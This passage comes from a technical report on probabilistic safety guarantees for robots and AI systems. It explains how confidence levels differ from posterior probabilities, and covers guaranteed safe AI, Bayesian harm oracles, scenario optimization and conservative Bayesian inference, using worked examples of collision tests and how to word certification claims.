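Let p be the collision probability per manoeuvre. The robot passes the test with probability (1 − p)^1000 and then collides during a mission of ten manoeuvres with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. The chance that both happen is

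(1 − p)^1000 · [1 − (1 − p)^10].

The chance that a robot passes the test and then collides on a mission is largest when p is about 0.1%. Such a robot passes 37% of the time and collides on about 1% of missions, so the chance of both is 0.37%. The chance is lower for safer robots because they rarely collide, and for more dangerous ones because they rarely pass. The bound max(δ, ε) = 5% is more than ten times too high in this case because it must also hold for much less informative tests.

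The 0.37% still refers to the log and the mission together. For a robot that has already passed, the chance of a collision on the next mission depends on the prior. Under the three priors used earlier, it is 1.0% (uniform), 0.5% (Jeffreys) and 1.8% (Beta(2, 100)), all below ε. Even in the population where 99% of candidate designs are unsafe and two thirds of the certificates are false, certified robots collide on only 2.6% of missions on average, because the unsafe ones exceed the 0.3% limit only slightly.

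This comfort depends on the test being long compared with the time in service. The chance that a robot passes its thousand test runs and then collides can reach 3.5% if it performs 100 manoeuvres in service, and 25% if it performs 1,000. The comfort also depends on the model having only one unknown probability. In a model with many states, a policy chosen from the log may rely on transitions that looked safe there by chance, and if the confidence set misses the true model, it may miss by a lot.

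### What guaranteed safe AI promises

Researchers hope to give numerical safety guarantees for AI systems well beyond robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research programmes under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The approach it proposes has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification according to the model. The learned transition models in this report are simple world models.

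The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing power grows. The definition doesn't tie the guarantee to one kind of probability. World models can express uncertainty as a probability distribution (the Bayesian approach) or as a set of possibilities without probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). A verifier that takes the worst case over a confidence set uses the second approach, so its ε comes with a coverage probability δ.

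In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a case where we have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most w (their ε) at each of n steps. If the verifier has proved that a policy is safe according to the model, they write, we should believe that it will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − w)^n. This is correct if w limits our degree of belief that the model is wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If the limit applies only to each step considered separately, the errors could fall on different steps in different cases, and the guaranteed probability is 1 − nw. With w = 5% and ten steps, that is 50% instead of 60%.

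A developer who used δ in place of w would wrongly treat the coverage of a confidence set as a belief about the set obtained and apply it separately at each step. A 95% procedure captures all the transition probabilities at once for at least 95% of logs, so raising 0.95 to the tenth power would count the same possible error ten times. This misuse also makes the system look less safe.

The paper also gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one in a million miles. A vehicle with a rate of exactly one in a million would pass that test about 37% of the time, so the claim has a confidence level of only 63%. Reaching 95% would take three million miles. The probability that the claim is true depends on the prior. It is 63% with a flat prior on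 the failure rate, 84% with the Jeffreys prior, and 26% with a prior that rises in proportion to the rate near zero. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example to introduce testing and go on to argue that testing alone is not enough, but the example also shows how easily a clean record can be read as a claim about probable safety without anyone choosing a prior.

### A Bayesian oracle with a coverage guarantee

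*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops one version of the verifier. It considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to rely on the theory that predicts the greatest harm. That would block almost every action if the set included a few far-fetched theories, so the verifier weights each theory's prediction by the theory's posterior probability. An AI system would then refuse an action if a plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

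In the simplest case, where the data are independent draws from one distribution, the method picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least the true one. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so a developer cannot tell whether the current log is long enough.

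For data that depend on one another, they give bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Despite the Bayesian machinery, this is coverage, and the misreading would be especially natural here because the posterior is in plain view. A simplified version of the reasoning shows how a posterior can lead to a coverage guarantee. For a true model P∗, consider the ratio prior(P∗)/posterior(P∗ | D). By Bayes' rule it equals Pr(D)/Pr(D | P∗), and its average over logs from P∗ is at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives

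Pr( posterior(P∗ | D) < δ · prior(P∗) | P∗ ) ≤ δ.

The true model rarely loses almost all of its prior probability. If a verifier keeps every model whose posterior is at least δ times its prior, the set will contain the true model for at least a fraction 1 − δ of logs. The models outside the set have a total posterior probability below δ, because each has less than δ times its prior and the priors add up to at most 1. With δ = 0.05, the set therefore has at least 95% coverage and at least 95% posterior probability, although the second figure is meaningful only to someone who accepts the prior.

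The drawback is a wider set. After a thousand clean runs, with a uniform prior and δ = 5%, the set for the collision probability reaches 0.99% instead of 0.30%. The approach also does not help if the prior excludes the true theory. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give the true theory some weight, and they assume enough computing power to approximate the posterior well, which remains an open problem for a realistic world model.

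*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on systems that meet their specification "with a probability that can be guaranteed". That phrase could mean that the system fails on at most a fraction ε of occasions, that the method of verifying it succeeds for a fraction 1 − δ of data sets, or that someone should believe, to a stated degree, that it is safe. A system could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

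*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep learning a world model while a verifier works on a simplified version of it. It cites methods that measure the error introduced by the simplification and promises guarantees while the agent is running. An error measured from data is an estimate, so a guarantee built on it has a δ as well as an ε. The agent would also update its model repeatedly, and each update is another chance for the confidence set to exclude the true dynamics unless one δ covers the whole sequence, as in Prajapat and colleagues' theorem.

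## What a developer can correctly claim

The developer with a thousand clean runs has to put a sentence in front of a regulator. The one to avoid is:

> There is a 95% probability that this robot collides in fewer than 0.3% of manoeuvres.

The test supports this sentence only if someone supplies a prior, and the sentence doesn't mention one. Three other sentences are correct, provided that the runs are independent and conditions in service match those in the test. Each is useful for a different decision.

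### A claim about the procedure

> We decided in advance to make 1,000 runs and to certify the robot only if none ended in a collision. The robot passed this test. A robot that collides in 0.3% of manoeuvres or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

Here the 5% describes what an unsafe robot would do, so the sentence remains true after the log is recorded. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain confidence in the same way for road tests of autonomous vehicles. They warn that this confidence and Bayesian confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both. Hoekstra and colleagues accept a similar reading, in which a confidence interval contains the values that a significance test would not reject.

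A regulator can use the procedural claim to set one rule for every applicant. The rule limits how many unsafe designs pass, even if the regulator doesn't know how many applicants are unsafe. To limit the share of certificates that are false, the regulator also needs to know the pass rate, because the limit is δ/Pr(certified).

Campi (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency*, credits his colleague Simone Garatti with comparing the two points of view to those of a seller and a buyer. The seller needs to know how good the method is to set prices and policies, while the buyer wants to know about the single item on offer.

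Campi's example is an urn with 100 red and white balls in unknown proportion. The seller draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and estimates the share of red balls. The estimate is within 0.08 of the truth more than 99% of the time, whatever the urn contains. The seller then offers a ticket that pays 1 if the next ball is red, at a price slightly above the estimate plus 0.08. Over many urns, the seller will not lose money in the long run, despite knowing nothing about their contents beforehand.

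Suppose the estimate for one urn is 0.72. Someone who is sure that the urn holds 70 red balls knows that this estimate is within 0.08 of the truth, while someone who is sure that it holds 50 knows that it isn't. The buyer of a single ticket needs this kind of knowledge to judge the estimate, but the seller doesn't.

### A claim about the test and the mission together

> Whatever the robot's collision probability is, the chance that it passes the test and then collides on its first mission of ten manoeuvres is at most 0.37%.

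This figure is useful to an insurer or operator who commits before the test. If 10,000 robots take the test and those that pass each fly one mission, the insurer should expect at most 37 collisions. Once a particular robot has passed, the figure is no longer an upper limit on its chance of colliding.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, prove a guarantee of this type for AI agents. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but is untested. It limits how much likelier the new policy may make any action than the safe one does, and it sets the limit from data that the safe policy has already produced. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the guarantee reads

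E[ loss on the next action ] ≤ α,

where α is the risk the user is willing to tolerate. As in conformal prediction, the average is over the calibration data as well as the next action, so it doesn't limit the violation rate after any one calibration.

### A claim about this robot

> If we considered every collision probability equally plausible before the test, there is now a 95.1% probability that this robot's is below 0.3%. If we start instead from an earlier version's record of one collision in 100 runs, the probability is 84.2%.

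An operator deciding whether to use this particular robot needs this claim, because it can be weighed against costs. Suppose a collision costs as much as 80 missions earn. A mission is then worth running if the chance of a collision is below 1.25%. The uniform prior gives 1.0%, and a prior based on the earlier version's record gives 1.8%. The operator would run the mission under the first prior but not the second, so the report needs to state which prior it used.

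### Making δ too small to matter

Many control engineers would say that if δ is one in a billion, it hardly matters what δ is a probability of, because nobody will ever encounter a confidence set that excludes the true dynamics.

The argument is common in work on the scenario approach, a method for designing controllers under uncertainty. The designer draws N random scenarios, such as gusts of wind or values of an unknown mass, and finds the best design that works in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, show that the design fails in at most a share ε of all possible scenarios, with confidence 1 − δ, if

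N ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + d ),

where d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust. The formula applies to convex problems, a class that computers can solve efficiently. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, the designer can set it to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, which they call "in practice zero". Their worked example has three adjustable quantities, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and needs 5,206 scenarios. With δ = 5% the formula would give 1,200. A δ that is 500 million times smaller costs little more than four times as many scenarios.

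Later work repeats the argument. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) describes values as low as 10⁻¹² as common and speaks of "practical certainty", but adds that the number of scenarios can still be too large for the solver. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) applies the approach to Markov decision processes with unknown parameters and finds that raising the confidence level to 0.9999 barely weakens the guaranteed bound. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses a smaller δ at every iteration, but the number of scenarios grows only slowly.

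Extra scenarios take little effort when a computer generates them, but much more when each one is a run of a real robot. A longer test is also harder to pass. The table shows how many collision-free runs the developer needs to certify a collision probability below 0.3%, and how often each of two robots that meet this limit would pass.

| δ | Clean runs needed | Robot colliding in 0.01% of runs passes | Robot colliding in 0.1% of runs passes |
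|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 998 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6,898 | 50.2% | 0.1% |

At δ = 10⁻⁹, a robot three times safer than the limit almost never gets its certificate. A developer who can do only 1,000 runs has to accept a weaker bound. If none of those runs has a collision, the developer can claim at the same δ only that the collision probability is below 2.05% per manoeuvre, which gives ε = 18.7% for the mission.

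Misreading the confidence level as a probability that the model is correct is still an error, but where developers can collect enough runs, a tiny δ removes most of the harm. Whatever the prior, the posterior probability of a miss is at most δ on average over logs, so with δ = 10⁻⁹ that probability reaches 0.1% for at most one log in a million. In the earlier example where 99% of designs are unsafe, two thirds of the thousand-run certificates were false. With 6,898 runs, about one certificate in five billion would be false.

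### Where practical certainty runs out

The defence depends on the developer not being in a very rare case, and scenario researchers have shown what can happen in such a case. In *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, Garatti and Campi ask what a designer can conclude after seeing how many of the sampled scenarios determined the design. A design that depends on few of them tends to be more reliable, which might seem to justify putting the observed number into the formula.

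The counterexample has two kinds of constraint. Most are V-shaped, and a share q are U-shaped and easier to satisfy. One constraint determines the design only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped constraint. That design fails for at least a share 1 − q of new constraints. With 20 samples and q = 10%, the tempting formula would give 95% confidence that the design fails at most 13.9% of the time, but it fails at least 90% of the time. Such a sample turns up about twice in 10¹⁸ attempts, so the guarantee made before sampling still holds, but it is no use to a designer who has drawn this sample.

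Garatti and Campi conclude that without extra information, nobody can make a meaningful claim about the risk given the observed number of determining constraints. They also prove that a fairly mild prior on how many constraints are likely to determine the design is enough. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) shows that the tempting formula is exactly right if the probability of seeing that number stays the same however many more samples the designer draws. This condition fails in the counterexample, where the probability of a single determining constraint shrinks rapidly as the sample grows. The condition concerns the source of the data, so the designer would have to know that it holds from something other than the sample.

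The probability that a certified candidate is bad is at most δ/Pr(certified), so the guarantee weakens as fewer candidates pass. At δ = 10⁻⁹ this bound is small unless hardly any candidate passes. But a program that automatically generates and tests a billion bad candidates could still produce up to one false certificate on average, and it would report that candidate.

A strongly adverse prior also causes problems. If the engineer is right about the bad brakes, the robot has at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing 6,898 runs without a collision, and the certificate would still be false if it did. Most engineers who saw such a log would start to doubt their judgment of the brakes or suspect a fault in the logging software.

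The logging software is the more serious problem, because the assumptions behind a test are far more likely to fail than one time in a billion. Suppose the logger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being broken and never recording a collision. In the population where 99% of designs are unsafe, a broken logger gives every unsafe design a clean log, while only about half of the few safe designs get one when the logger works. The probability that a certificate is false is then 16%, although δ is 10⁻⁹. Even if only half of the designs are unsafe, the probability is 0.2%, which is two million times δ.

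Dependence between runs can cause similar problems. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that in earlier studies small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions. Reducing δ makes sense only until it is small compared with the doubt about the assumptions. If that doubt is around 1%, a δ of 0.1% is small enough, and the developer would do better to put the effort of the remaining 4,600 runs into checking the logger and testing on wet floors.

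### Conservative Bayesian inference

The developer still needs an answer for the operator who asks about this robot, and the answer depends on a prior that nobody can fully justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that can be justified. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed it for safety-critical software, at first for systems such as nuclear plant protection, where assessors often have good reasons for one or two beliefs but not for a whole prior distribution.

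The assessor states only those beliefs, which are consistent with infinitely many priors. The method finds the prior that gives the worst answer once the data are taken into account, and reports that answer.

For the robot, suppose the design goal was a collision probability of at most g = 0.01%, and the assessor gives a probability θ that the robot meets it. The claim to be tested is again that p is below b = 0.3%. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at g, because among robots that meet the goal, those are the least likely to produce a clean log. It puts the remaining 1 − θ at b, because among robots that break the limit, those are the most likely to produce one. After n clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

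θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

With n = 1,000, the two likelihoods are 0.9999^1000 = 0.905 and 0.997^1000 = 0.0496. For θ = 50%, the result is 0.905/(0.905 + 0.0496), or 94.8%.

| Prior probability θ of meeting the goal | Lowest posterior probability of p < 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 258 |
| 50% | 94.8% | 1,014 |
| 10% | 67.0% | 1,771 |
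| 1% | 15.6% | 2,596 |

An assessor who thinks the goal was probably met needs fewer runs than the usual test, and a sceptical one needs more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for autonomous vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the usual method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

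θ remains a judgement, but it is a single number that people can argue about. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be as safe as intended. Testing can never support a claim stricter than the goal, because the worst prior always puts the good robots exactly at g.

The worst prior also depends on the question, and the one above is no longer the worst if the assessor wants to know how likely a collision is on the next mission. With θ = 50%, that prior gives a probability of 0.25% after 1,000 clean runs. Lowering the bad robots' rate from 0.3% to about 0.14% raises the probability to 0.38%, because bad robots with the lower rate are more likely to survive the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism.

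A single collision can sharply lower the probability that a developer can claim. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the goal was met and believes that no robot can have a collision probability below one in a million. One collision in 1,000 runs then cuts the lowest posterior probability that the goal was met from 99.4% to 5.7%. With that collision, the worst prior is one in which robots that meet the goal almost never collide, so the collision is strong evidence that this robot doesn't meet it.

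Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a more extreme version. They studied a monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle's planned action go ahead, and that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the two failure probabilities combined, one failure of a known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. This happens because, under the worst prior, a good monitor only ever fails in the other way. Setting a minimum for each type of failure avoids this. An assessor who isn't told the type keeps some confidence, so coarser data lead to a more optimistic answer, which Salako and Muhammad warn can be dangerous.

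*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to learned models. It estimates the probabilities of transitions that lead to catastrophic failure, choosing the prior that makes each expected probability as high as possible. As the warning about reusing priors implies, the worst prior for one transition may not be the worst for a whole mission.

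Zhao and colleagues also consider software updates, which matter for any AI system that changes often. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure that it is at least as safe, but about 170 million, far more than the old version, if the assessor is only 80% sure. A vague belief that an update did no harm reduces the required mileage much less than a well-founded belief that the system met its goal.

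### Reporting coverage and a posterior range

A careful report could give both a confidence level and a posterior probability, because each guards against errors that the other allows. For the thousand-run test, it would state the 95% confidence level and a posterior probability ranging from 84.2% to 98.6% across the three priors used earlier.

A developer can choose three favorable priors, and a prior outside those three can give a figure below the reported range. The table for conservative Bayesian inference is better in this respect, because each row gives the worst case for its θ and a regulator who distrusts the developer can read a lower row.

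Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is confusing to attach a probability to a claim that already contains one. They pass on Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put a probability about the system inside the claim and support it with its own argument. For the robot, the claim would be "the collision probability on a mission is at most 2.96%", and any statement of confidence would stay outside it. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually instead of in text to executives with little technical background.

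If a developer can include only one sentence, the procedural claim is the safest because it is true without a prior. But a reader can still misread "an unsafe robot would pass 5% of the time" as "5% of the robots that pass are unsafe".

Neither Barrett and colleagues nor Hoekstra and colleagues tested whether their suggestions reduce misreading, and the surveys give only indirect evidence. In the Dutch survey, replacing "probability" with "confident" made little difference, and master's students did only slightly better than first-year students on the probability version. The mathematicians and statisticians in the Chinese survey did better, but they may have differed from the others before starting their degrees. A direct test would show randomly chosen readers different versions of the same certificate and ask them whether to put the robot into service.
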